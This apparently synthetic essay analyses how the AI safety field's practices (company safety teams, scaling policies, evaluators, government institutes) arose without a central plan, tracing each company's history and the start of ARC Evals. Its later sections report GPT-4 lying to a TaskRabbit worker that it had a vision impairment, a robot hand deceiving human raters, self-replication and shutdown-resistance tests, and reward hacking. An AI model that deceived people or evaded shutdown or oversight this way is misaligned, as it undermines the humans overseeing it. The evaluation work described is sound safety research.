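# The AI safety field's strategy as emergent rather than designed

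## What it means for a strategy to be emergent

The AI safety field consists of the companies, nonprofits, funders, researchers and government bodies that work to reduce severe risks from advanced AI, such as its use in building weapons of mass destruction or the loss of human control over it. No organization in the field can give orders to the rest, and its members have never agreed to a common plan. Yet four practices are so common in the field that a newcomer could easily mistake them for parts of a single programme.

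Many AI developers have a safety team, which studies or reduces the risks of the developer's own systems. Anthropic (which builds Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) all have people doing this work.

Developers also publish capability-threshold policies, which set out the safeguards required when a model reaches specified capabilities, such as giving real help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

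Evaluation organizations are separate from the developers and test models for dangerous capabilities or behaviour. One of them, Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), worked with Anthropic on that first policy.

Government safety institutes test advanced AI and research its risks, usually without any power to regulate. Britain and the United States announced theirs in the autumn of 2023, and other governments followed.

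Somebody may have planned the AI safety field's strategy. The field is small, many of its leading figures know one another, and a handful of funders have paid for much of the work done outside AI companies. Or the strategy may have emerged from each organization doing what seemed sensible at the time. The management scholar Henry Mintzberg spent several decades studying the same question in businesses and governments, and his vocabulary is a good place to start.

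### Strategy as a pattern

*Patterns in Strategy Formation* (Mintzberg, 1978) defines strategy as "a pattern in a stream of decisions." People usually use the word to mean a plan made before acting, but Mintzberg thought this a poor definition for research, because a researcher who looks only for plans will miss whatever an organization did consistently without one. *Tracking Strategies*, the book that collects his studies, later refers to a stream of actions instead. The change suits an outside observer, who can see what a company does but can rarely see when, or whether, anyone decided to do it.

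An intended strategy is what the actors planned to do, and good evidence of it must date from before anyone knew the outcome. The realized strategy is the pattern in what they actually did. Where the two match, the strategy was deliberate. A plan they did not carry out is an unrealized strategy. A realized pattern that formed without a prior intention, or despite one, is an emergent strategy. An organization can have all of these at once if it carries out part of its plan, drops the rest, and also does things it did not plan.

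Mintzberg's favourite example was the National Film Board of Canada, a government film producer whose output he tracked from 1939 to 1975. *Crafting Strategy* (1987) describes how one of the board's films ran much longer than expected. The board had to distribute it through cinemas, and so learned by accident how to market a feature film. Other filmmakers noticed and started making long films too. Eventually the board had a feature-film strategy, in the sense that it kept producing feature films, although no one had ever proposed that it should.

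Each filmmaker in this story meant to make a particular film, but nobody intended the pattern the films formed. A strategy is emergent when nobody intended the pattern, even if every action in it was deliberate. This distinction matters a good deal for AI safety, because people set up safety teams and government institutes on purpose.

Mintzberg and Waters (1985), in *Of strategies, deliberate and emergent*, treated the two words as the ends of a continuum and set out what a pure case of each would require. A perfectly deliberate strategy has three conditions:

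1. The organization had precise intentions, spelled out in concrete detail before it acted.
2. Virtually everyone in it held those intentions, either as their own or because they accepted them from their leaders.
3. The organization realized the intentions exactly, so that no market, technology or political force outside it interfered.

A strategy is perfectly emergent when actions are consistent over time even though no one intended them to be. Without that consistency, there is no realized strategy.

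Purely deliberate and purely emergent strategies are both very rare. Almost no strategy meets the third condition for being purely deliberate, which requires an environment that the organization can fully predict or fully control, or that is entirely harmless to its plans. Purely emergent strategies are rare because it is hard to imagine a group acting consistently for years without any member noticing the pattern and starting to encourage it. It is therefore more useful to ask where a real pattern lies on the continuum between the two, and which parts of it somebody intended.

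### The eight types in between

Mintzberg and Waters drew eight types of strategy from their cases and placed them along a line from most deliberate to most emergent. The list here roughly follows that order.

| Type | How the pattern arises |
|---|---|
| Planned | Leaders write precise formal plans and enforce them with controls, in surroundings they can predict or command. |
| Entrepreneurial | One leader in personal control follows a private vision, and can change it at will. |
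| Ideological | The members share a vision, and socialization keeps them to it. |
| Umbrella | Leaders set boundaries or broad targets, and others choose what to do inside them. |
| Process | Leaders control hiring, structure and procedure, and leave the content of strategy to others. |
| Unconnected | A person or unit with loose ties to the rest forms its own pattern, without central intentions or against them. |
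| Consensus | The actors adjust to one another and converge, with no central or common intention. |
| Imposed | Something outside the organization dictates the pattern or removes the alternatives. |

The feature films began as one filmmaker's unconnected strategy and became a consensus strategy as colleagues joined in. A strategy can change type in this way, which is one reason to trace a practice from its first instance instead of classifying it as it stands today.

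Many people would call the umbrella and process types planning, though many others would not. Mintzberg and Waters called them deliberately emergent. A leader who hires inventive people and lets them choose their projects intends to get results but does not know what they will be. A foundation that funds capable researchers on those terms is in much the same position. Whether the AI safety field's funders fit this description bears on the case that the strategy was planned.

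### A field has no leaders

These ideas are hard to apply to the AI safety field because it has no clear boundary and nobody in charge. The studies in *Tracking Strategies* cover six businesses, two cases from government, an architectural firm, a university and one professor, mostly over three or four decades each. All of these have a boundary, and in all but the professor's case some people manage others.

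Most of the eight types of strategy assume that there is either a centre or an outside. Planned, entrepreneurial, umbrella and process strategies need leaders, and an unconnected strategy needs a centre to be separate from. An imposed strategy must come from outside, which is hard to apply to a field that counts government bodies among its members, since a government order may come from within. Only the consensus type clearly applies to the field unchanged, though the ideological type may too, because it can rely on shared belief instead of command.

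Mintzberg himself moved towards problems of this kind. *Emergent Strategy for Public Policy* (Mintzberg and Jorgensen, 1987) applied the idea to the public sector. In *Worldly Strategy for the Global Climate* (Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2018), Mintzberg, Etzion and Mantere turned to climate change, a problem that nobody is in charge of. They examined twelve responses to it, including the Paris Agreement, the Sierra Club's campaign against coal plants, a Finnish meat substitute and Tesla's electric cars, and judged them "a collection of separate strategic positions more than an integrated strategic perspective." Some of the responses were thoroughly deliberate, but the set as a whole was not. Mintzberg and his co-authors regretted this because they thought real progress would need governments, businesses and civil associations to reinforce one another.

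Danish wind power, one of the twelve, comes close to the sort of history that matters here. It began in rural communities in the early 1970s, with simple turbines designed by a carpenter, Christian Riisager, and a mechanic, Karl-Erik Jørgensen. Enthusiasts improved the designs at local "wind meetings," and owners formed an association to press for safety and reliability. The state then supplied research money, subsidies and a certification scheme. Mintzberg, Etzion and Mantere write that legislation of this kind can "render deliberate what has emerged from civil society." A pattern can therefore be emergent at first and deliberate later, in which case a single label for its whole history would be wrong.

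The climate study also suggests handling the missing leaders by specifying whose strategy is being described. Anthropic's policy of September 2023 was a deliberate strategy of Anthropic. Twelve companies have such policies, and that pattern across the field can be emergent even if each company planned carefully. Mintzberg and Waters had already allowed for this inside organizations, where an unconnected strategy counts as emergent for the organization whether or not the person behind it acted deliberately. For the field, the relevant intention is about what the field as a whole would do.

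Ordinary usage may require a strategy to belong to someone, so some readers will feel that "strategy" is the wrong word. They can substitute "pattern" throughout without changing the argument.

A larger gap is that the study had to explain variety among twelve climate initiatives with little in common, while an account of the AI safety field has to explain similarity. The field's organizations are rivals, charities and states with different interests and funders, yet they have ended up doing things that look alike.

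### Why organizations come to resemble each other

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell wrote about organizational fields. A field is all the organizations that together make up a recognized area of life, such as the producers of a service and their suppliers, customers and regulators. DiMaggio and Powell observed that new fields tend to start out diverse and then grow steadily more uniform, whether or not this makes anyone more efficient. They identified three sources of this uniformity.

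Compulsion comes from organizations that others depend on, through laws or informal pressure such as a large customer's or funder's expectations. Imitation is a response to uncertainty. When managers do not understand a technology well or cannot define success exactly, they copy an organization that seems to know what it is doing, which takes little effort and is easy to defend. Shared professional training gives staff who went to the same schools and attend the same conferences the same idea of how an organization should run, and they take it with them when they change jobs. DiMaggio and Powell warned that the three often operate together and are hard to separate in practice.

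They also predicted that organizations would come to resemble each other fastest where a field depends on few sources of money, where it deals a lot with the state, where its technology is uncertain or its goals are ambiguous, and where there are few visible organizational models to choose from. AI safety fits nearly all of these conditions well. Nobody knows how to prove that an advanced AI model is safe, and in the autumn of 2023 a company wanting to write a capability-threshold policy had very few existing ones to read. If they are right, the field's organizations should converge quickly with or without a planner, so their convergence is weak evidence that there was one.

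Political scientists have studied the same thing among governments and call it diffusion. Elkins and Simmons (2005), in *On Waves, Clusters, and Diffusion*, proposed reserving that word for processes marked by "uncoordinated interdependence." This excludes cases where everyone follows a common plan and cases where everyone reaches the same answer alone. They split diffusion into adaptation and learning. In adaptation, other people's choices change one's circumstances, as when a company without a safety policy starts to look reckless because its competitors have one. In learning, other people's choices provide information, such as a document showing that something can be done.

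Copying rivals and learning from them should have different effects when a practice gets expensive. If the rivals give up a policy, a company that adopted it because they had it loses its reason to keep it, while a company that learned something from the policy still has that knowledge.

### Telling design from emergence

When groups make similar choices, the similarity alone shows little about how it arose. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026) examines the public lists in which governments record their own uses of AI. The lists look alike and cluster in time and place, but the study does not conclude that governments copied each other. They may have faced similar administrative problems, drawn on widely circulating ideas, or had few words available for describing an AI system. According to the study, identifying the mechanism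 requires evidence of a relationship among the adopters, such as a borrowed template, technical assistance, membership of a professional network, or a record of the designers' decisions.

The same caution applies to capability-threshold policies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* cites a comparative analysis from Oxford that found the companies' documents increasingly share a high-level structure but differ in terminology and specificity. The shared structure could have arisen independently, since there are only so many ways to write "if the model can do this, we will do that." The analysis also found that the documents mostly ignore the wider literature on risk management. This is better evidence that the companies were reading each other's policies, though still weak. Companies working separately would probably have drawn on that literature at least some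 of the time, since it is where other dangerous industries keep their methods.

If the field's strategy had been deliberately designed, there would be a dated memo, grant proposal or talk from before a practice spread that described the practice and named who ought to adopt it. Such a document is not enough by itself, because people in this field write proposals constantly and a few will come true by luck. The author must also have had some means of getting the practice adopted, such as money, staff or access to ministers, and the adoptions must have happened through those means. For example, the grant went to the group that built the institution, or the adviser drafted the text. Recollections from after the success are much weaker evidence, because founders tend to remember having foreseen things.

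The best evidence of imitation is shared wording, especially shared features that serve no purpose. Two companies that both test whether a model helps with biological weapons may have worried independently about the same danger. If they also sort dangers into the same number of levels, with the same labels in the same order, one has almost certainly read the other's document, or both have read a third. Each copy should also appear long enough after the original for someone to have read it and drafted a version. Where imitation is strong, the number of adopters is a misleading sign of a document's merits, since an observer can learn little more about them from eleven copies than from the original.

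When actors are compelled to adopt a practice, they face a deadline and a penalty for refusing. Adoptions cluster before the deadline and are less common among actors the requirement doesn't cover. Compulsion is harder to identify when the pressure is soft, as when a government invites companies to a summit and asks them for a promise. Such cases require checking whether the companies already followed the practice, and whether companies with nothing to fear from that government also adopted it.

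If actors adopt a strategy independently in response to the same pressure, they should do so at nearly the same time, after a common shock such as the release of a startling new model. They should also have little contact with each other and solve the same problem in visibly different ways. Shared training makes independence much harder to establish, because two people who spent years in the same small research community can reach the same answer without consulting each other and still hardly be independent. In such cases, their careers are better evidence than anything they wrote.

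The reasons adopters give for a policy are relevant to all four explanations, but they are the least trustworthy of this evidence. A company benefits from saying it acted out of conviction when it copied the policy, or that it was leading when it was forced to act. Its statements are credible mainly when they go against its interest, such as when it credits a competitor.

A pattern that arises through imitation without a planner, or through independent responses, counts as emergent at the level of the field. Whether a compelled pattern is emergent depends on who compels it. A legislature that writes a practice into law intends the whole pattern, so the pattern is deliberate from then on, whatever it was before. A company that publishes a policy hoping its rivals will copy it is a harder case, because it has an intention about the field but no authority over it. That intention makes the pattern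 somewhat more deliberate, and how much more depends on whether the rivals adopted the policy because of what the company did to spread it.

The emergent reading would be wrong about any one practice if someone with the means to spread it had written a plan for doing so beforehand, and most of the adoptions could be traced to that plan. It would be wrong about the pattern as a whole if the same people had done this for all four practices. It would also fail if the safety teams, policies, evaluators and institutes shared little more than their names, because there would then be no consistency in action, and so no realized strategy of any kind to explain.

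Calling a strategy emergent is partly a claim that nobody planned it. Failing to find a plan is limited evidence for that claim, because most of the relevant memos are private. Dated plans for the field, written by the people best placed to steer it, would be better evidence. If those plans left out the four practices, or included them only after they had begun to spread, that would be good evidence that the pattern formed without their direction.

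## How safety teams came to exist inside AI companies

Safety teams are the oldest of the four practices. At Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, they formed largely because people who feared advanced AI kept choosing to build it themselves. Someone worried about the technology founds or joins a developer, and a safety team forms there. Later, some of its members fall out with the company's leaders over priorities and leave to found another developer, which does safety research from the start. The company they left hires replacements, so both companies then have safety teams.

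The idea that people worried about advanced AI should build it themselves is older than all three companies. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) recounts how Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build safe advanced AI. The institute later gave up on building AI and turned to its dangers. It also ran a conference, the Singularity Summit, where two of DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel in 2010. Thiel became one of their first big investors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funded and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky had not planned these outcomes, and by then he was calling for a worldwide halt to developing advanced AI.

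### DeepMind's ethics board

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. In a 2011 interview, Legg ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, with an engineered pathogen close behind.

DeepMind's founders used their bargaining power to ask for safety commitments when Google bought the company in January 2014. Google agreed to set up an ethics board and not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. In a 2019 article in The Economist's magazine 1843, Hal Hodson described a further agreement that would give the board control of any artificial general intelligence (a system with roughly the full range of human abilities) that DeepMind created.

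DeepMind's founders clearly intended this, but little of it lasted. Google never published the board's membership. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended years of negotiation in which DeepMind sought more independence. In 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to build AI weapons.

DeepMind's founders had bargained for a board with control over the technology when they sold the company, but they got a research group instead. The reported terms of the sale don't mention such a group. By 2016 DeepMind's researchers were publishing on safety, including a paper with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute on how to interrupt a learning system without teaching it to avoid interruption. Legg wanted safety research, so DeepMind created the team deliberately. But it was a much weaker safeguard than the board, because the board could have stopped a project and a research team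 can usually only advise.

### OpenAI as a response to DeepMind

Google's purchase alarmed Elon Musk, who had invested in DeepMind. His lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in Oakland in April 2026, made much of the company's early correspondence public.

In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first." A month later he sent Musk a five-part plan for a lab. He wrote that "safety should be a first-class requirement" and proposed that five people, including himself and Musk, govern the technology. Musk agreed to all of it. OpenAI launched that December as a nonprofit.

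Musk told the jury that OpenAI grew out of an argument with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "specieist" for putting human survival above that of AI, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. He also testified that his talks with Page had persuaded him of the need for a nonprofit, according to Michigan Public (2026). Musk was recalling events from eleven years earlier while suing over the company's nonprofit status, so his testimony deserves less weight than the emails. OpenAI's lawyer questioned him about other emails he had written before the founding about what legal form the lab should take, PBS reported. The judge accepted an advisory jury's verdict against Musk in May 2026 and dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

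The testimony and the emails agree about Google, and later correspondence is consistent with them. In September 2017, during a struggle over control of OpenAI, its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, reminded Musk that they both feared Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship." Sutskever also told Musk that his proposed structure for OpenAI could make Musk a dictator.

OpenAI's founders intended to affect the whole field by creating a counterweight to one company, but the result was a second well-funded competitor. Anyone who distrusted OpenAI could now argue that someone more responsible should build advanced AI first, as Musk, one of its founders, did when he started xAI in 2023.

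A safety team was a smaller part of the plan. In his emails, Altman made safety a requirement but didn't say who would work on it, and the launch announcement didn't mention a team. In 2015 it was hard to say what such a team would do day to day.

### Work that a company could hire for

Until about 2014, most technical research on the risks of advanced AI was theoretical and dealt with idealized agents that maximize a mathematical measure of value. One example in Burden et al. is the shutdown problem. A system that values being switched off too little will resist it, and a system that values it too much will try to get itself switched off. Making the system exactly indifferent also has bad side effects. The problem is real, but a company training neural networks to play Atari games in 2015 had little use for someone who worked on it.

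*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (June 2016) offered work that did suit such a company. Its authors were Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané of Google, John Schulman of OpenAI, Paul Christiano of Berkeley and Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford. They defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that arises from the poor design of real AI systems, and illustrated five research problems with a cleaning robot:

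- **Side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because going through it is quicker.
- **Reward hacking.** Its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it covers the mess up.
- **Scalable oversight.** It should check with its owner before throwing out something valuable, but cannot ask about every object.
- **Safe exploration.** It may try out new ways of mopping, but it must not try a wet mop on an electrical socket.
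- **Distributional shift.** What it learned in one kind of building may be dangerous in another.

Machine-learning researchers could run experiments on all five without having a view about superintelligence. The paper mentions more extreme risks but argues that researchers can usually make more progress by discussing accidents in terms of existing methods. This made hiring much easier, because a manager could advertise a job in robustness and someone with an ordinary doctorate could apply.

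"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was meant to bring safety into mainstream machine learning, and it largely succeeded. There is no sign that its authors also planned to staff companies' safety teams, although their own career moves did much of that. Amodei moved to OpenAI in 2016 and led its safety work. Christiano followed in 2017 and Olah in 2018. Jan Leike worked on safety at DeepMind, where he and his colleagues turned problems like those in the paper into simple test environments in 2017. He moved to OpenAI in 2021 and Anthropic in 2024. The companies' teams resemble each other partly because some of the same people built them, which fits DiMaggio and Powell's third source of uniformity, shared professional training, better than it fits imitation.

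### How human feedback became a product

The most successful idea to come out of these teams began as an answer to the problem of specifying goals. It is hard to define exactly what a good summary is, or even a good way of walking, and a system that optimizes a slightly wrong definition can do something quite different from what its designers wanted. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike, Legg, Amodei and two colleagues had the system learn the goal from people's judgments instead. The paper was a collaboration between safety researchers at two rival companies, OpenAI and DeepMind.

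The method has three steps, which repeat:

1. A person watches two short clips of the system's behaviour, A and B, and picks the better one.
2. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each clip a score that predicts such choices. If R(A) and R(B) are the total scores, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%.
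3. The system trains by trial and error to earn high scores from the reward model.

People had to judge less than 1% of what the system did, because the reward model scored the rest. But in one experiment, a simulated robot hand fooled them by learning to hover between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers therefore saw the method as only a first step toward overseeing systems whose work people cannot easily check.

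OpenAI's researchers then applied training from human feedback to language. After its initial training, a language model continues text, so it may well respond to a question with more questions. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's alignment team collected example answers and rankings from about 40 contractors and used them to train GPT-3 further. People preferred the answers of the resulting model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original with 175 billion. Even for the largest version, this extra training used under 2% of the computing power used to train the original GPT-3.

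Training models on human feedback was cheap enough that no company needed a safety argument to adopt it. OpenAI made models trained this way the default for its customers in January 2022, and ChatGPT, released that November, used much the same method. Anthropic and DeepMind also trained their own assistants on human feedback that year. The technique soon became a normal part of making a chatbot, and much of the work moved to people who would not describe themselves as safety researchers.

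Christiano defended the research in a January 2023 essay. He argued that it had sped up AI progress only modestly, because companies would soon have found other ways to make their models useful, and that harder kinds of oversight had to start from something like it. Critics replied that it had turned an awkward research tool into a mass product and helped set off a race. Both sides may be partly right. The inventors wanted AI systems to do what people asked, which is also what customers pay for. As far as their writings show, they did not set out to launch a consumer industry.

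Companies had a business reason to keep safety researchers whose work improved the product. That reason does not apply to research on systems far more capable than any yet built, because such research uses a lot of computing power and does not improve anything a company can sell that year. A safety team's survival is therefore poor evidence that the company is willing to spend money on safety for its own sake.

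### The split that produced Anthropic

In December 2020 OpenAI announced that Amodei, by then its vice-president of research, was leaving. He and a handful of colleagues planned a new project that would probably focus "less on product development and more on research." They founded Anthropic in 2021. The founders included Olah, several of the people behind GPT-3, and Amodei's sister Daniela, who had overseen safety and policy at OpenAI.

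In a November 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei said the split came from a disagreement about how to build AI responsibly and whether the leaders could be trusted to do so. He denied that the cause was OpenAI's 2019 deal with Microsoft, a billion-dollar investment that outsiders often blame. He said it was more productive to leave and carry out one's own vision than to argue with someone else's. He also described a "race to the top," in which Anthropic would set an example and its rivals would feel pressure to follow it.

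This amounts to an intention about the whole field, but Amodei was speaking almost four years after the founding, when he had every reason to present the founding as part of a plan. The announcement of December 2020 is better evidence because it was written at the time, and it describes a research group with little interest in products. Anthropic released its first public chatbot, Claude, in March 2023. It explained that month that much safety research needs access to the most capable models, which are very expensive to build, and that selling products helps to pay for them. The founders chose each of these steps, but they ended up in a commercial race that nothing in the 2020 announcement suggested.

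The race to the top cannot explain why OpenAI and DeepMind created safety teams, since both had one before Anthropic existed. It may help explain why the companies kept them, and it is more relevant to practices that Anthropic introduced, such as its Responsible Scaling Policy.

OpenAI lost many of its most experienced safety researchers in the split. Leike joined from DeepMind in January 2021 and rebuilt the alignment team, which went on to train GPT-3 with human feedback. The split thus led to twice as many safety teams, though nobody at either company had planned this.

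### Superalignment

OpenAI made its largest promise to a safety team on 5 July 2023, when it announced a new group called Superalignment. Sutskever and Leike would lead the group, which had four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said human feedback would not be enough because people cannot reliably judge the work of such systems. The group would try to build an automated researcher of roughly human ability, then use large amounts of computing power to run it on the problem.

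In July 2023, OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to superintelligence alignment over four years. It expected to acquire much more compute in that time, so the pledge was far smaller than a fifth of the company's total computing power, which is what many people took it to mean. OpenAI did not publish how it would calculate the amount or a schedule for providing it.

The team published *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* in December 2023. It used a small model to represent a human supervisor and a large one to represent a superhuman system. When the team trained GPT-4 on the often mistaken answers of a model about as capable as GPT-2, GPT-4 could perform close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks. A strong model can apparently learn to do better than its weak teacher, though the same approach worked poorly for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer. OpenAI also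 offered $10 million in grants to outside researchers, partly with money from Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive.

By then the team's position had weakened. In November 2023 Sutskever, then on OpenAI's board, had voted to dismiss Altman, who returned within five days after nearly all the staff threatened to quit. Sutskever lost his board seat. He announced his departure on 14 May 2024, and Leike resigned at the same time. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." OpenAI dissolved the team that week, a little over ten months into its four-year programme, and said it was integrating the work more deeply into its other research.

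Jeremy Kahn then reported, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and never gave it close to the promised 20%. The sources were anonymous, and some may have had grievances, but Leike said much the same under his own name, and OpenAI has not published figures that contradict them. Once OpenAI closed the team, it was hard to argue that most of the computing might have come later in the four-year period.

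Superalignment began as a deliberate strategy, with named leaders, a deadline and a budget, but most of it was never carried out. OpenAI had set out to concentrate this research in-house. Within a year, much of the leadership had left for competitors, repeating the earlier pattern. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks of the team's end to lead similar work. In June, Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, a new developer whose only stated product was safe superintelligence. Schulman, who had taken over OpenAI's alignment research, moved to Anthropic in August.

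### Leaving and staying in 2026

The departures that drew the most attention in the autumn of 2026 were from Anthropic and OpenAI. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, writing that neither it nor OpenAI, where he had also worked, was acting responsibly. Press coverage often grouped him with safety staff, but according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares would have vested, which makes his sincerity easy to believe. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but feared what the pressure to race would lead to.

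Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and wrote that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence." A senior employee gains little by saying this about his own company, which is a reason to take it seriously. Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) observed that this time important staff who were staying agreed in public.

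David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and wrote the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic in October, he criticized the company's day-to-day practice of "iterative deployment," which means releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He argued that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026) and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power stations, where layers of backup keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and making sure its models did not advance faster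 than its ability to manage them, according to Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026).

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, published an open letter asking people who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies. Bengio (2026) argued that their safety work was not slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with releasing the next model. He also thought people in their position were prone to motivated reasoning, and said he had been guilty of it himself for years.

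Bengio conceded that there are real reasons to stay, above all that employees have far more information and resources than outsiders. Some of the research also needs access to unreleased models. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he wrote that many of his former colleagues also stay because they believe less conscientious people will take their places if they stop. Coxon saw this attitude as a kind of fatalism, in which people accept the race and try to make their part of it as safe as they can.

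The strength of these reasons depends on whether safety staff can change a company's decisions when doing so is expensive. Superalignment suggests that they often can't. The best recent evidence that they can is OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short in the company's own safety tests. Without people to design those tests and report the bad results, OpenAI might well have released the model. One shelved model does not settle the question, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that safety teams are only for show.

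The argument about replacements is harder to judge. OpenAI found a committed successor when Amodei's group left, then lost both Leike and Schulman within three months in 2024. A company can probably replace one departing researcher with someone just as worried, but it could not replace everyone who agreed with Bengio if they all left at once. The remaining teams would consist of the people least inclined to object. Bengio would answer that the companies would also find it harder to recruit and to present themselves as responsible. Nobody has tested this, because researchers have always left a few at a time.

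Where people go has started to change. Coxon said he was leaving the industry altogether. Benton went to METR, the evaluation organization, because he thought the public would not support restraint while only the companies could see how fast AI was advancing. Bengio wants recruits for LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in 2025, and Canada and Germany have committed over $200 million to its work. His call for people to leave is a deliberate attempt to change the field's pattern. But LawZero is also building AI, on the grounds that an organization with no shareholders can do it more safely. Altman and Musk started OpenAI as a nonprofit for much the same reason.

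## How independent evaluation organizations arose

METR, the organization Benton joined, began in 2022 as a project inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a Berkeley nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI. Beth Barnes, another former OpenAI researcher, ran the project, which was named ARC Evals. She reported to Christiano and took advice from Holden Karnofsky, who at the time helped run Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder.

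In a 2022 hiring notice, the Alignment Research Center wrote that its evaluation project should clarify what the danger from AI would look like, estimate how far off it was, and produce measurements that developers could base commitments on. For instance, a developer whose model passed a capability threshold might promise not to train a larger one until that model also met a threshold for alignment, meaning that it does what people intend. The team would test models before release "as a warm-up to stronger commitments in the future." The center also warned applicants that it expected "to pivot a lot."

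In the talk *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, Barnes (2023) described the plan more fully. She thought a company might build a catastrophic system because it wrongly believed the system was safe, or because it knew the risk but expected a rival to do something just as dangerous. A good test would correct the mistaken belief, and if companies agreed to a standard based on the test, each would have less reason to fear the others. She wanted to write the standard early, persuade some friendly companies to sign up, and then ask governments to make it mandatory. She hoped this would gain about a year at a critical time, but was not sure exactly what path the plan would take.

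### Could a model copy itself?

ARC Evals started by asking only whether a model running on a server could get money and computing power, make copies of itself and resist attempts to shut it down. Barnes explained that many accounts of an AI catastrophe include this step, and that a model incapable of it would probably also be incapable of rapidly improving itself. She acknowledged that the test would miss other dangers, such as a model that cannot act alone but can help someone build a biological weapon.

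A language model only produces text, so the researchers wrote a program to turn its text into actions. The program gave the model a goal and a short list of commands, then repeatedly ran the command the model chose and returned the result. The model could run code, reason in writing, or hand part of the job to another copy of itself. When an action might do real harm, such as sending a fraudulent email, a researcher intercepted it and made up a plausible response.

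In her talk, Barnes showed OpenAI's text-davinci-003, then one of the most capable public models, attempting to improve its own program. It searched a file sensibly, got a blank result, and then summarized matches that did not exist. It also tended to delete all the files on its server. Barnes was not worried about that model, but she pointed out that a few years earlier it would hardly have made sense to ask whether a language model could copy itself.

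### The GPT-4 test

OpenAI and Anthropic both gave ARC Evals access to models before release. The *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document OpenAI published with the model in March 2023, describes how ARC Evals tried GPT-4 on tasks such as phishing a particular person, setting up another language model on a new server and hiding its traces. ARC Evals found the model ineffective at copying itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown.

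This was a weak assurance, as OpenAI acknowledged. ARC Evals could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the tasks) and never had the version that OpenAI released. ARC Evals later showed that the difference between versions mattered. In August 2023, it reported testing four programs it had built on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude on 12 tasks. The programs completed only the easiest tasks, but the released GPT-4 completed three more than an early version. OpenAI had trained the released version to be more helpful and less harmful, without targeting these tasks.

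Most people remember the test for GPT-4's exchange with a worker on TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs, rather than for its limitations. GPT-4 hired the worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment.

The model needed much more help than most retellings suggest. According to ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example*, the researchers told it to hire a human, supplied the TaskRabbit account and a false name, and operated the web browser for it. When it got stuck, a researcher replaced its reasoning with a hint to go back to the worker. The CAPTCHA expired before the model could use the answer, so the attempt failed. But the model wrote the lie about its eyesight itself, after reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot.

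ARC Evals wrote that the episode got "more attention than we anticipated." The small team had become the best-known example of an outsider testing a frontier model, largely because of that anecdote.

### From a project to a type

ChatGPT had made AI a political subject by then, and several groups suddenly wanted the kind of evaluations ARC Evals was doing. In May 2023 *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, by researchers from Google DeepMind, Anthropic, ARC and several other institutions, called on developers to test for dangerous capabilities and for a tendency to use them harmfully. In July several companies promised the White House that they would test for self-replication, among other things. An ARC Evals recruiting advert, *Generalist Software Engineer, Web Dev and ML focus*, credited the team's work with making people take this test for granted. The claim is plausible, even though adverts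 flatter the employer, because self-replication was an obscure thing to test for in 2022 and it is hard to see where else the companies would have got the idea.

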